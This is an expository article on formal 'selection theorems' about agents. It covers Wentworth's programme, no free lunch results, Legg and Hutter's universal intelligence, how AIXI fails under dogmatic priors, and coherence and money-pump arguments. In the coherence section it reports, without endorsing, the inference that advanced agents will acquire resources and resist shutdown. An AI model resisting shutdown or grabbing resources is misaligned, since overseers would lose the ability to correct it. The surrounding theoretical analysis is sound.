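# Formal results about intelligent agents with the optimiser and the environment abstracted away

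## What is abstracted away and what kind of result remains

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a trading firm, an animal or a trained neural network. Most research on agents concerns particular ones. An engineer might study how one training method shapes one network, or a biologist how one species came to forage as it does. A smaller body of work leaves out the process that produced the agent and most of the detail of the world in which it acts. Researchers assume only that an agent scores well on a stated measure across a stated range of worlds, and try to prove how it must choose, what information it must hold, or how it must work inside. A proof that never mentions neural networks will still hold when engineers stop using them. However, a high score may reveal little about the agent,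 and much of the difficulty lies in finding out how much it does reveal.

### A small example

A cleaning robot has to return to its charger every night and can take a left or a right corridor. In one building, the left corridor gets it there in time with probability 0.8, and the right one, which is often full of boxes, with probability 0.2. The building and its boxes are the *environment*. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed. This robot chooses at random, going left with probability 0.9. The manufacturer keeps or discards designs based on their chance of reaching the charger, which is the *performance metric*. The *optimiser* is whatever process produces or picks the design. It could be an engineer who scraps bad prototypes, a market in which makers of poor robots go bankrupt, or gradient descent, the standard method of training neural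 networks, which adjusts a network in many small steps that each improve its score.

This policy succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The best possible policy always goes left and scores 0.8. *Regret* is the shortfall between the two, which Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, states as a fraction of the best score. Here it is 1 − 0.74/0.8 = 0.075, or 7.5%. In this building, each percentage point of probability on the wrong corridor adds 0.75 percentage points of regret. So regardless of who designed the robot or how, any policy with regret of at most 7.5% takes the wrong corridor at most one night in ten.

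If we add a second building with the two corridors swapped, the pair forms a very small *environment class*, the set of possible worlds over which a claim is meant to hold. In the second building, the old policy has a success probability of only 0.26 and a regret of 67.5%. A policy that keeps its regret to 7.5% in both must go left at least nine nights in ten in one building and right at least nine nights in ten in the other. This performance requirement therefore implies that the policy's choice depends on some observation that differs between the buildings, such as a sign at the entrance.

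### Wentworth's programme

The wish for a general theory of selection is older than the literature on AI. In *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published after his death, Price (1995) called for a mathematical theory that would cover natural selection, trial-and-error learning and the rise and fall of firms, modelled on Shannon's theory of communication. He deliberately defined selection without reference to any preference or decision behind it.

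John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, set out a programme with a narrower target. Roughly, a selection theorem is a result about which "type signatures" of agents a process such as natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour in some broad class of environments. The term comes from programming, where a function's type signature gives the kind of data that goes in and the kind that comes out. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction for non-specialists, gives the example of "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which are different functions with the same type signature. Wentworth divides an agent's type signature into representation (the agent's main components and the data structures that can represent them), interfaces (what passes between the components, and between them and the environment) and embedding (how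 this abstract description relates to the physical or other low-level system that implements it).

Two faulty mopping robots, adapted from the same introduction, show how these matters affect performance. One prefers a polished floor when the floor is bare and a bare floor when it is polished, so it polishes and strips the same room for ever. Its goal component takes the floor's current state and returns the state to aim for next. A robot whose goal component assigns each state a single number, and which acts only to raise that number, cannot fall into this loop, because returning to an earlier state would lower the number. The other robot represents the world as the pixels in its camera, so if someone holds up a photograph of a different room, it starts to clean the room in the photograph. The same representation would work well in the video game Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything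 a player needs to know, so which type signature does well depends on the environment.

A selection theorem typically assumes some parts of the type signature and derives others. The coherence theorems about betting, for example, assume an agent that interacts with the world only through the bets it accepts, and derive a utility function and a probability distribution. Wentworth expected most early results to be partial in this way and hoped they would eventually merge into a few fundamental theorems of agency. A couple of years later, Thomas Kwa commented on Wentworth's post that he had not seen much research on such theorems, and wondered whether they were too hard for the field at that stage. Nayebi's paper, which explicitly uses Wentworth's style of argument, is among the more recent attempts.

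### The analogy with sorting

In a review of Wentworth's post, the LessWrong user DragonGod compared selection theorems to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time or memory a problem requires, regardless of which program solves it. The review's example is sorting by comparison, and a list of five items is enough to illustrate the argument.

Suppose an algorithm must sort five distinct items and can get information about their order only by comparing two at a time. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orderings. Each comparison has two outcomes, so we can draw any such algorithm as a branching tree, with the first comparison at the root, a branch for each outcome, and a leaf wherever the algorithm stops and returns a rearranged list. Two orderings cannot share a leaf, because the algorithm would then rearrange both inputs in the same way and get at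 least one wrong (Goodrich and Tamassia, 2015, *Sorting Lower Bound*). The tree therefore needs at least 120 leaves. Six comparisons allow at most 2⁶ = 64 leaves and seven allow at most 2⁷ = 128, so any such algorithm needs at least seven comparisons for some ordering.

Seven comparisons also suffice. The first three compare *a* with *b*, *c* with *d*, and then the larger items of the two pairs. After relabelling if necessary, this gives *a* < *b* < *d* and *c* < *d*. Two more comparisons, starting with *b*, place *e* among *a*, *b* and *d*. At most three items are then known to be below *d* besides *c*, so two comparisons are enough to place *c* among them. This is how the Ford–Johnson algorithm sorts five items. According to *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022), the algorithm is optimal for every list of up to 11 items. The counting argument gives a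 lower bound that is sometimes below the true minimum (29 instead of 30 for twelve items) but never above it.

The proof uses no facts about how the algorithm works or who wrote it. Chawla remarks in the lecture notes *Sorting Lower Bound* that the proof covers algorithms nobody has yet invented. It does assume, as *Notes on the Lower Bound for Sorting with Comparisons* spells out, that the algorithm is deterministic, always sorts correctly, and gets information about the items only by comparing them. The bound depends on these conditions. Chawla notes that an algorithm can beat it by exploiting special properties of the data, such as all the items being small integers. Likewise, if only 16 of the 120 orderings could occur, the same counting would give a minimum of four comparisons.

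For agents, the optimiser corresponds to the programmer and is likewise left out. Correct output on all 120 orderings corresponds to a high score across an environment class, and the restriction to comparisons corresponds to an assumed interface between agent and world. DragonGod hoped that selection theorems could in this way guarantee safety properties of AI systems, much as complexity theory guarantees facts about running time. DragonGod also hoped that properties which optimisation favours in the limit would become more robust as systems grow. The review acknowledges that such a neat bound is unusual even in computer science. It does not mention a further difference, which is that the sorting bound applies to every correct algorithm, whereas a property that optimisation favours need not belong to every agent that scores well.

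### When the optimiser can be ignored

The same review contains a much stronger claim about optimisers. DragonGod wanted to extend the programme from agents to all products of optimisation, partly because base language models fit the usual picture of an agent poorly, and proposed to describe an optimisation process by its objective alone. DragonGod justifies this in a footnote with the opinion that any two optimisation processes with the same objective functions, configuration space (the set of designs they search) and "optimisation power" are "identical for our purposes". For theorems about the limit of optimisation, even the power can be ignored.

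The footnote does not define optimisation power. One common measure is the share of all possible designs that would score at least as well as the one the process found, where a smaller share means more power. Under that definition, the claim does not follow from its terms alone. For example, two processes could each search a million possible designs and reliably find one that only a thousand designs can match or beat. They would have equal power, yet one might always return robots that carry a map of the building, while the other always returns robots that have memorised a list of turns. Experiments would have to show whether real optimisers differ in this way.

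How much the claim matters depends on the logical form of the theorem. A *universal result* has the form "every policy whose performance across environment class *E* exceeds a threshold has property *P*". The corridor inference and the sorting bound are both universal. Such a result holds for any policy that clears the threshold, whichever optimiser produced it. A *tendency result* has the form "selection will usually produce policies with property *P*". Its truth depends on which of the many high-scoring policies the optimiser reaches, and therefore on where the search starts and on the optimiser's *inductive bias*, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. A tendency result for one optimiser can also hold for another, but this has to be shown separately.

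Wentworth allows both forms. He says a selection theorem may concern all optima, "broad" optima, "most" optima, or optima under one particular kind of selection pressure. A mathematician can prove a claim about most optima by counting, without modelling the optimiser, but the claim yields a prediction about real systems only if the optimiser reaches the various optima roughly in proportion to their number.

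One can in principle write out any policy as a *lookup table*, a list that pairs every possible history of observations with an action (or, for a policy that randomises, with the odds of each action). The table behaves exactly as the original does, so it earns the same score. No threshold on the score can therefore guarantee a property that lookup tables lack. The claim that capable agents contain a separate planning module, for example, can be true as a tendency, or under an added limit on memory or computation, but it cannot follow from performance alone for every agent.

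### Three kinds of conclusion

Theorems of either form also differ in what they establish about the agent. An *as-if result* shows that the agent's choices fit a certain description, but doesn't claim anything about what happens inside the agent. A robot that always turns left in the first building chooses as if it had estimated both corridors and taken the better one, but a bent axle could produce the same behaviour. Nayebi puts the classical representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage in this category. They show that agents that satisfy certain axioms of rationality behave as if they maximised expected utility.

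Other theorems show that an outsider can recover information about the environment from the agent's behaviour. Someone who knows only that the robot has low regret in both buildings can watch which way it usually turns and learn which corridor is better without entering either. Nayebi's result for environments that the agent fully observes is a more elaborate version of this. The agent is given a series of goals, each of which makes it bet on whether some transition will happen often or rarely. An observer can use the odds with which it takes each side to calculate approximate *transition probabilities*, the chances of reaching each next state given the current state and action. The policy therefore contains the information, in the sense that a procedure exists for extracting it, but where and in what form the agent stores it remains an open question.

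A conclusion about *internal structure* requires more. Suppose that the sign at the entrance is out of sight by the time the robot reaches the fork. This is a case of *partial observability*, in which the current observation does not reveal the full state of the environment. Unless the robot leaves itself a mark on the floor, low regret in both buildings now requires it to be in a different internal state after each sign, which takes at least one bit of memory. Nayebi proves quantitative results of this type and contrasts them with older work in control theory, which showed that an optimal controller *can* run on an estimate of the hidden state but left open whether it has to. Results like Nayebi's establish only that the agent keeps a distinction, not which data structure holds it. They also cover only the distinctions that the tests require. If the left corridor were better in both buildings,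 a robot could ignore the sign without increasing its regret, and no theorem could show that it remembers the sign.

### From dominated to selected out

Several of the results that Wentworth counts as selection theorems are about *dominated strategies* and do not mention selection. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. Wentworth acknowledges this, writing that one would expect the better strategy to be selected "all else equal", but showing that it would be takes a good deal more argument.

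The robot that polishes and strips the same floor is dominated by one that stops after polishing, which leaves every room at least as clean and uses less polish. For the wasteful design to disappear, there must be a process that discards designs, and its metric must count the polish. The trials must also expose the fault, because the two robots tie if every trial ends after the first coat. The process must also be able to reach the better design. Dominance establishes that a better strategy exists, but natural selection and gradient descent move through the space of strategies in limited steps and may never reach it. Finally, the better design must not have a drawback that the theorem leaves out, such as needing a more expensive processor.

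Summarising Wentworth's post for a newsletter, Rohin Shah stated the missing premise that something selects for agents that do not waste resources. Adding this premise turns a coherence argument into a selection argument. Even the dominance step in coherence arguments is disputed, since *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem shows agents who do not maximise expected utility to be liable to dominated strategies. In a follow-up post, *Some existing selection theorems*, Wentworth singles out the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing repeated bets, because, unlike coherence arguments, it is directly about selection. It gives a reason to expect that those who bet this way will be the ones left, but not a reason why anyone *should* do so.

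The need for suitable trials also makes it hard to choose an environment class. A proof generally needs a class rich enough to expose every fault that the proof rules out. But a richer class makes the theorem harder to apply, because it is harder to find a real process that confronts agents with all the situations in the class, or at least penalises them for failing there.

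## Why some restriction on environments is unavoidable

A theorem that held in every conceivable environment would have almost no content, even though it would apply to any agent anywhere and nobody could object that the real world lay outside its assumptions. When every environment counts equally, a high score no longer separates one kind of policy from another.

### Eight strings of three bits

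Suppose the world is a string of three bits and all eight strings, from 000 to 111, are equally likely. An agent sees the first two bits and has to predict the third. If it always repeats the second bit, it is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111 and wrong for the other four. If it always predicts the opposite of the second bit, it is right for exactly those other four. Every rule, however sophisticated, is right half the time, the same as a coin toss, because each of the four possible openings belongs to two strings, one ending in 0 and one in 1, and any prediction is right for only one of them.

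*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a general version by the same kind of counting. If there are *n* questions, each with *k* possible answers, and the agent has seen the correct answers to *m* questions, then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions still fit what it has seen. These functions divide equally among the possible answers to any remaining question. In the example, *n* = 3, *k* = 2 and *m* = 2, which leaves two functions, one for each answer. With ten possible answers instead of two, every rule would be wrong nine times out of ten, averaged over the functions that still fit.

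This is a serious problem for a selection theorem, because every rule achieves the best possible average score on the eight strings, one half, and so has zero regret. A theorem that low regret implies property *P* could be true here only if every rule had *P*. Requiring 90% accuracy on each string separately would not help much, since no rule would qualify and the theorem would be vacuously true. One half is the highest score that any rule can reach on every string, and only the coin toss reaches it.

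### The theorem for search and selection

The best-known result of this kind is about search. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) consider a finite set of candidates, such as designs for a robot, and objective functions that give each candidate one of finitely many scores. A search algorithm examines one new candidate at a time, choosing each based on the candidates and scores it has already seen. Wolpert and Macready proved that, averaged over all possible objective functions, any two algorithms have the same probability of producing any given sequence of scores after the same number of steps. Any performance measure that depends only on those scores, such as the best score found, therefore has the same average for both.

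The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The sets of candidates and costs are finite. Wolpert and Macready point out that digital computers meet this condition automatically.
- Only new candidates count, so an algorithm gets no credit or penalty for returning to an old one. In prediction, according to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), the counterpart is to test a learner only on cases outside its training data.
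- Performance depends on the costs found and on nothing else, such as running time.
- All cost functions have equal weight in the average.

With three candidates and costs of 0 or 1, there are eight cost functions, again written 000 to 111. Suppose an algorithm has two steps to find a candidate with cost 0. The first step succeeds for four of the eight functions, whichever candidate the algorithm tries. The second step succeeds for two of the remaining four, whichever other candidate it tries. Every algorithm therefore succeeds for six of the eight functions. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that always moves towards higher costs is on average as good at finding low costs as one that moves towards lower costs. Two algorithms can still differ on individual functions, and Wolpert and Macready show that such head-to-head comparisons sometimes favour one of them.

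Past success gives no reason to prefer one agent to another either. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of natural selection. In an infinite population, each creature computes a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same set of numbers. Each day the creatures receive one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. Suppose the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with all functions in equal shares, only one in 19 of the survivors will pass a test on a new number on the fourth day, the same rate as on the first. Selection improves performance on new tests only if some functions are more common than others in the initial population. This might happen if simple mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones.

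### How much structure breaks the tie

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all search algorithms perform equally well on a finite set of equally likely cost functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which candidate has which cost, for any function in the set, produces a function that is also in the set.

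The three strings with a single 0 (011, 101 and 110) form a set closed under permutation. Any algorithm that looks at two candidates finds the 0 in two cases out of three. If we remove 110, an algorithm that examines the first two candidates always succeeds, whereas one that examines the first and third succeeds only half the time. Igel and Toussaint report that sets closed under permutation are a negligible share of all possible sets, and that practical problem classes are unlikely to be among them. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that when the candidates form a continuum, algorithms no longer perform equally well on average, except in a few extreme cases.

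Real learning problems also seem to have a lot of structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, argues that the problems people care about have much in common and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit them. If so, the no free lunch theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) gives a quantitative reason for similar optimism. The classical theorem allows data to be spread evenly over all inputs, but if the data are known to be concentrated on a small part of them, a learner needs far fewer examples to ensure that its error on new data stays close to its error on the training data.

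Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data have simple structure, but they ask what "simple" is relative to and why anyone should expect the structure to continue. Appealing to past success runs into the same difficulty that the creatures faced on the fourth day. For a theorem about agents, however, it may be enough to state the assumed structure openly and claim nothing about worlds without it.

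### Weighting simple worlds more heavily

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to keep almost every world and still have some agents do better than others. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then give it a numerical definition:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all environments μ in E.

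- π is the agent's policy, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward, so it may still contain chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The programs run on a fixed universal computer, the *reference machine*.

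Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have equal weight. The formula halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program, which is a mathematical version of Occam's razor. An environment with a ten-bit description has weight 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has weight 1/1,048,576. A policy that loses a hundredth of a point in the first cannot make up the loss by raising its score from 0 to 1 in ten environments of the second kind.

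The measure is more informative than a uniform average, because a policy with a very high score must do well in most simple environments. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. AIXI has the highest score. It is a theoretical agent that treats the weights as its initial beliefs, updates them on what it observes, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

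### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it. This criterion needs no weights on the environments, but it rules out no policies in the class of all computable environments. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal in that class, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed that every other policy is too.

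The wasteful mopping robot and its rival show how the proof works. They behave identically until the floor is polished, when the rival stops and the wasteful robot strips the floor. In some possible building, events unfold in the same way up to that point, but from then on a robot receives the maximum reward for ever if it strips the floor and nothing if it doesn't. The supposedly better robot does worse in this building, so it does not dominate the wasteful one.

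Leike and Hutter construct such a "buddy environment" to keep any policy from being dominated by any rival. The environment only has to reproduce a finite history and then check a single action, so it is computable even when the policy is not. They also note that buddy environments need only finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments. An argument that selection will remove dominated agents therefore depends on excluding buildings like the one above.

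### Changing the reference machine

Weighting the environments restores differences between policies, but the weights depend on the reference machine. The same environment may have a short program on one machine and a long one on another. The difference in length has an upper limit, because each machine can simulate the other with a program of fixed length, but even a limit of ten bits allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change how agents compare.

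Leike and Hutter give an extreme example, using an environment designed around the first action of an AIXI built for one reference machine. An agent that starts with that action gets reward 0 forever, and an agent that starts with any other action gets reward 1 forever. A valid set of weights gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On the resulting scale, that AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

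Changing AIXI's beliefs while leaving the scale alone can also make it perform badly. Let the dogma be any computable policy, such as "do nothing". Suppose one environment behaves exactly like AIXI's original mixture of possible worlds while the agent follows the dogma, but gives reward 0 for ever after the first departure. This environment gets a weight of 0.5, and the original mixture gets 0.025. Both predict the same observations as long as AIXI follows the dogma, so no evidence can change the 20 to 1 ratio of their weights. Departing would earn nothing in the new environment and at most 1 in the original mixture, so its expected value is at most 1/21, or about 0.048. AIXI will therefore keep following the dogma whenever it expects more than 0.05 from doing so. If the dogma is to predict only every third bit correctly, AIXI will predict fewer bits correctly than random guessing would on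 average.

With suitable weights on the environments, any computable policy can score as close to the maximum as we like. So if a theorem showed that all near-maximal scorers have property *P*, whichever machine defines the score, every computable policy would have *P*. A theorem can avoid this by fixing the machine, but its conclusion then holds only for agents that score well when that machine defines simplicity.

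### What defenders of simplicity can reply

Leike and Hutter say the machines in their proofs "should be considered unnatural", but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that the new machine and an ordinary machine can simulate each other with short programs, but this does not exclude every dogma. In the example above, the dogmatic machine needs only five extra bits to simulate the ordinary one. The extra bits the ordinary machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one mostly describe the ordinary machine and the dogma, and "do nothing" has a short description.

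Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but did not prove it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their use of a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Ebtekar and colleagues offer a newer defence. They give the reference machine access to everything the observer already knows, including all available programming languages, so "simple" means easy to reach from the observer's position. They then prove that another predictor can do substantially better than the resulting one only if its code contains extra information about the data, so the original choice of machine matters much less. This is a strong defence for prediction, where the learner sees the correct answer after every guess. But an agent often learns only about the actions it takes, and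 the theorem does not cover cases like the dogmatic AIXI, which never takes the action that would prove it wrong.

Forced exploration would reduce the influence of bad initial beliefs, but it is risky. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which eventually does well on average in every computable environment but has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

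Another option is to restrict the environments. Leike and Hutter mention a class in which an agent like AIXI eventually approaches optimal performance despite a dogmatic prior, provided it plans ever further ahead. In these environments, the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, and the agent can always return to any state, so no mistake is permanent. This rules out the threat of endless punishment that the dogmatic prior relies on. Theorems that recover a world model from an agent's behaviour also place conditions on the environment.

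### When a simple trick is enough

A class of environments can also be too narrow. Suppose it contains only mazes without loops, and the metric is whether the agent ever reaches the exit. An agent that keeps its left hand on the wall will always succeed, because following the wall takes it into and back out of any dead end until it reaches the exit. It needs no map, plan or record of where it has been, so we can infer almost nothing about how an agent works from a perfect score on this class.

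Wall-following can fail in a maze with loops, because an agent that starts beside a free-standing block of wall may circle it for ever. It can also do badly when performance is measured in steps. If a fork has a ten-step dead end on the left and an exit two steps to the right, an agent that follows the left wall takes 22 steps to get out instead of two. But counting steps rewards knowledge of the maze only if the agent has some way to acquire it, such as a sign at the fork or an earlier visit.

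A useful environment class needs enough variety that simple tricks fail and enough structure that some policies do better than others. The cleaning robot and its two corridors show how these requirements can conflict. With only one building, a bent axle that always turns the robot left is enough to do well. Suppose instead that the robot spends a single night in one of two mirror-image buildings, each equally likely. If there is no sign, a robot that goes left with probability *p* succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p* in the first building and 0.8 − 0.6*p* in the second. The average is 0.5 for every *p*, so all policies tie. With a reliable sign at the entrance, a robot that uses it can score 0.8, while one that ignores it still scores 0.5. If we add two more equally likely buildings in which the signs point the wrong way, every policy again scores 0.5.

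## Undominated choice and expected utility

The most cited theorems about rational agents judge an agent by its own preferences, so they avoid the problem of weighting worlds. Their usual conclusion is that an agent that never makes itself needlessly worse off must behave as if it maximised *expected utility*. That is, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

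### The coherence argument

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. We can therefore represent such agents as maximising expected utility.

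Authors who use the argument often infer that these agents will pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being shut down. A selection theorem would support the same inference about whatever survives a selection process, provided the process can find the better strategies and keeps them.

The usual illustration is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 dollars. A trader offers it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts every time, and after three trades it holds A again and has 97 dollars. If it had refused all three offers, it would still have A and 100 dollars.

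No utility function fits these preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

This pump works on an agent that considers only the offer in front of it. If the agent instead knows all three offers in advance, and knows that a refusal ends the series, it can reason backwards. It would pay for A if it held B, so trading C for B would really mean trading C for A and losing two dollars, and it prefers C to A. The agent will therefore accept C and decline B. It has then paid one dollar for something it prefers to A, so the outcome is not dominated. Philosophers have looked for series of offers that also exploit agents with foresight, but each such argument depends on assumptions about what the agent knows and how it plans.

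### Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Wald

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied an agent that chooses among lotteries, each of which gives known probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. Their theorem has four assumptions, or axioms, about the agent's preferences:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
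- *Continuity.* If it prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence.* Mixing L and M with a third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them it prefers.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. For example, let A be the best outcome, with utility 1, and C the worst, with utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has utility 0.7. The agent must then be indifferent between a lottery with a 50% chance each of B and C and one with a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of C, since both have an expected utility of 0.35.

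This theorem translates one description of an agent's preferences into another. It does not concern dominance or imply that an agent which violates an axiom will lose anything. It also takes the probabilities as given. In a discussion below *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth objects that those probabilities then need justification from outside the theorem and may not be the agent's own.

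Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*, from the same decade, characterises undominated policies. In its simplest version, the world is in one of finitely many states. A policy maps finitely many possible observations to finitely many actions, and may randomise. Each policy has an expected score in each state. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises the expected score under some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

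The cleaning robot from the earlier examples illustrates this. The left corridor succeeds with probability 0.8 in the first building and 0.2 in the second, the right corridor does the reverse, and there is no sign. The robot can also wait for a caretaker, who gets it to the charger with probability 0.4 in either building. Tossing a coin between the corridors succeeds with probability 0.5 in both buildings, so it dominates waiting. Likewise, whatever probability the robot gives to being in the first building, one of the corridors has an expected score of at least 0.5, so waiting is never the best choice. If the caretaker instead succeeds with probability 0.6, nothing dominates waiting, and it is the best choice for a robot that gives the first building a probability between one third and two thirds.

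Wald's theorem yields a probability distribution but no utility function, because it starts with a numerical score. As *There are no coherence theorems* points out, the theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The probabilities don't have to be accurate. A robot that always turns left is undominated even if it spends every night in the second building, where it fails four times out of five. Being undominated is therefore a much weaker condition than having low regret in each building.

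Other cited results leave similar gaps. Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from an agent's preferences, but it too starts from axioms and does not refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, but they constrain only the agent's degrees of belief. Thornley concludes that no theorem establishes the link between dominance and expected utility that the coherence argument needs. Money-pump arguments for the individual axioms might still support that link, and Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers one for each axiom. But these are philosophical arguments with debatable premises, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness.

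### Resources, changing tastes and hidden state

The trader can pump the agent only because the agent has a resource that it always wants and can give up in small amounts. If an agent with cyclic preferences gave up none of this resource in the swaps, it would just end up where it started. *Understanding Selection Theorems* lists such a resource among the assumptions of a typical coherence theorem. The resource has to be fungible, so that one unit is as good as another, and we have to be able to measure how much each agent has. In biology, reproductive fitness can serve as the resource, but it is a summary of how well organisms reproduce, so they can't trade it.

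Wentworth notes that coherence theorems imply utilities only over outcomes the agent can bet on, whereas economists and AI researchers often write down utility functions over entire states of the world. If a robot trades polish for battery charge, an observer can infer how it values one against the other, but if no offer depends on the state of a locked room, the observer can't tell from its trades whether it cares about that room.

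The agent's preferences also have to stay the same between trades. If they change, the agent may pay to swap A for B on Monday and pay to swap back on Tuesday, getting what it wants each time. Even with fixed preferences, a costly round trip need not be a mistake. In an example from AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, someone pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but if they wanted the trip, nobody has exploited them.

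Preferences can also depend on something inside the agent that an observer does not see. In Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The inconsistency disappears if we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two states. But the traveller cannot move directly from one to the other, so no choice can reveal a preference between them.

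Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the hidden state is the distribution of wealth. Suppose wheat and oil each cost a dollar per unit, and two traders have 100 dollars between them. One spends all her money on wheat, and the other spends all his on oil. If she has 70 dollars, the market buys 70 units of wheat and 30 of oil, but if she has 30 dollars, it buys 30 of wheat and 70 of oil. An outsider who knows only the prices and the total budget will see the market choose differently from the same options, although neither trader is wasting anything.

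### Options that cannot be compared

Completeness is the most disputed axiom. According to *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler 2025), preferences can be incomplete when someone thinks that several conflicting utility functions are reasonable guides. For example, a person might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album.

Being unable to rank the egg against the album differs from being indifferent between them. Let A be the egg, A-plus the egg and a dollar, and B the album. If the person were indifferent between A and B, the extra dollar would make A-plus better than B. With a *preferential gap*, the person prefers A-plus to A but still cannot rank either against B. No utility function can represent this by treating gaps as ties, because A and A-plus would both need the same utility as B, yet A-plus would need a higher utility than A.

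An agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always has to choose something. It may pick arbitrarily between A and B, and still pick arbitrarily after we add the dollar to one of them. Its choices then don't fit indifference between A and B.

A set of utility functions can represent such preferences. Suppose one function gives A, A-plus and B the values 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 2, 3 and 1. Both rank A-plus above A, but they disagree about B. If the agent prefers one option to another exactly when both functions rank it higher, it has the preferences described above. More generally, Nau proves in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that, without completeness, a standard set of axioms leads to a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. The utility of an outcome may depend on the state of the world in which it occurs.

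The gap can leave the agent worse off. Suppose the agent holds A-plus and a trader offers B for it. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers A for B, and again the agent may accept. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with A when it could have kept A-plus. If it decides each offer by tossing a coin, this happens one time in four.

The agent's preferences permit this loss but do not force it, unlike in the cyclic case. Thornley proposes preventing it with a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A-plus for B, the agent remembers A-plus and declines A because it is worse than A-plus. With the same coin, it now ends up with A-plus half the time and B the other half. Declining A does not go against its preferences, because it never preferred A to B. Thornley shows that, if the agent knows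 the possible trades in advance and can reason backwards through them, the rule protects it from every money pump for completeness without requiring it to act against its preferences.

The rule requires memory. If two agents with the same preferences both hold B and are offered A, the one that used to hold A-plus must refuse, while the other may accept. A theorem that assumes agents have no relevant internal state would therefore exclude the agents that can safely have incomplete preferences.

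Critics suspect that such an agent gradually comes to act as if its preferences were complete, because each choice restricts later ones. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) examines this worry formally. Petersen's agent considers whole plans and picks any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan previously dominated. He proves that such agents avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty, provided that no cycle in their preferences includes a strict preference. One version of the result, for agents that re-evaluate their plans at each step, also assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

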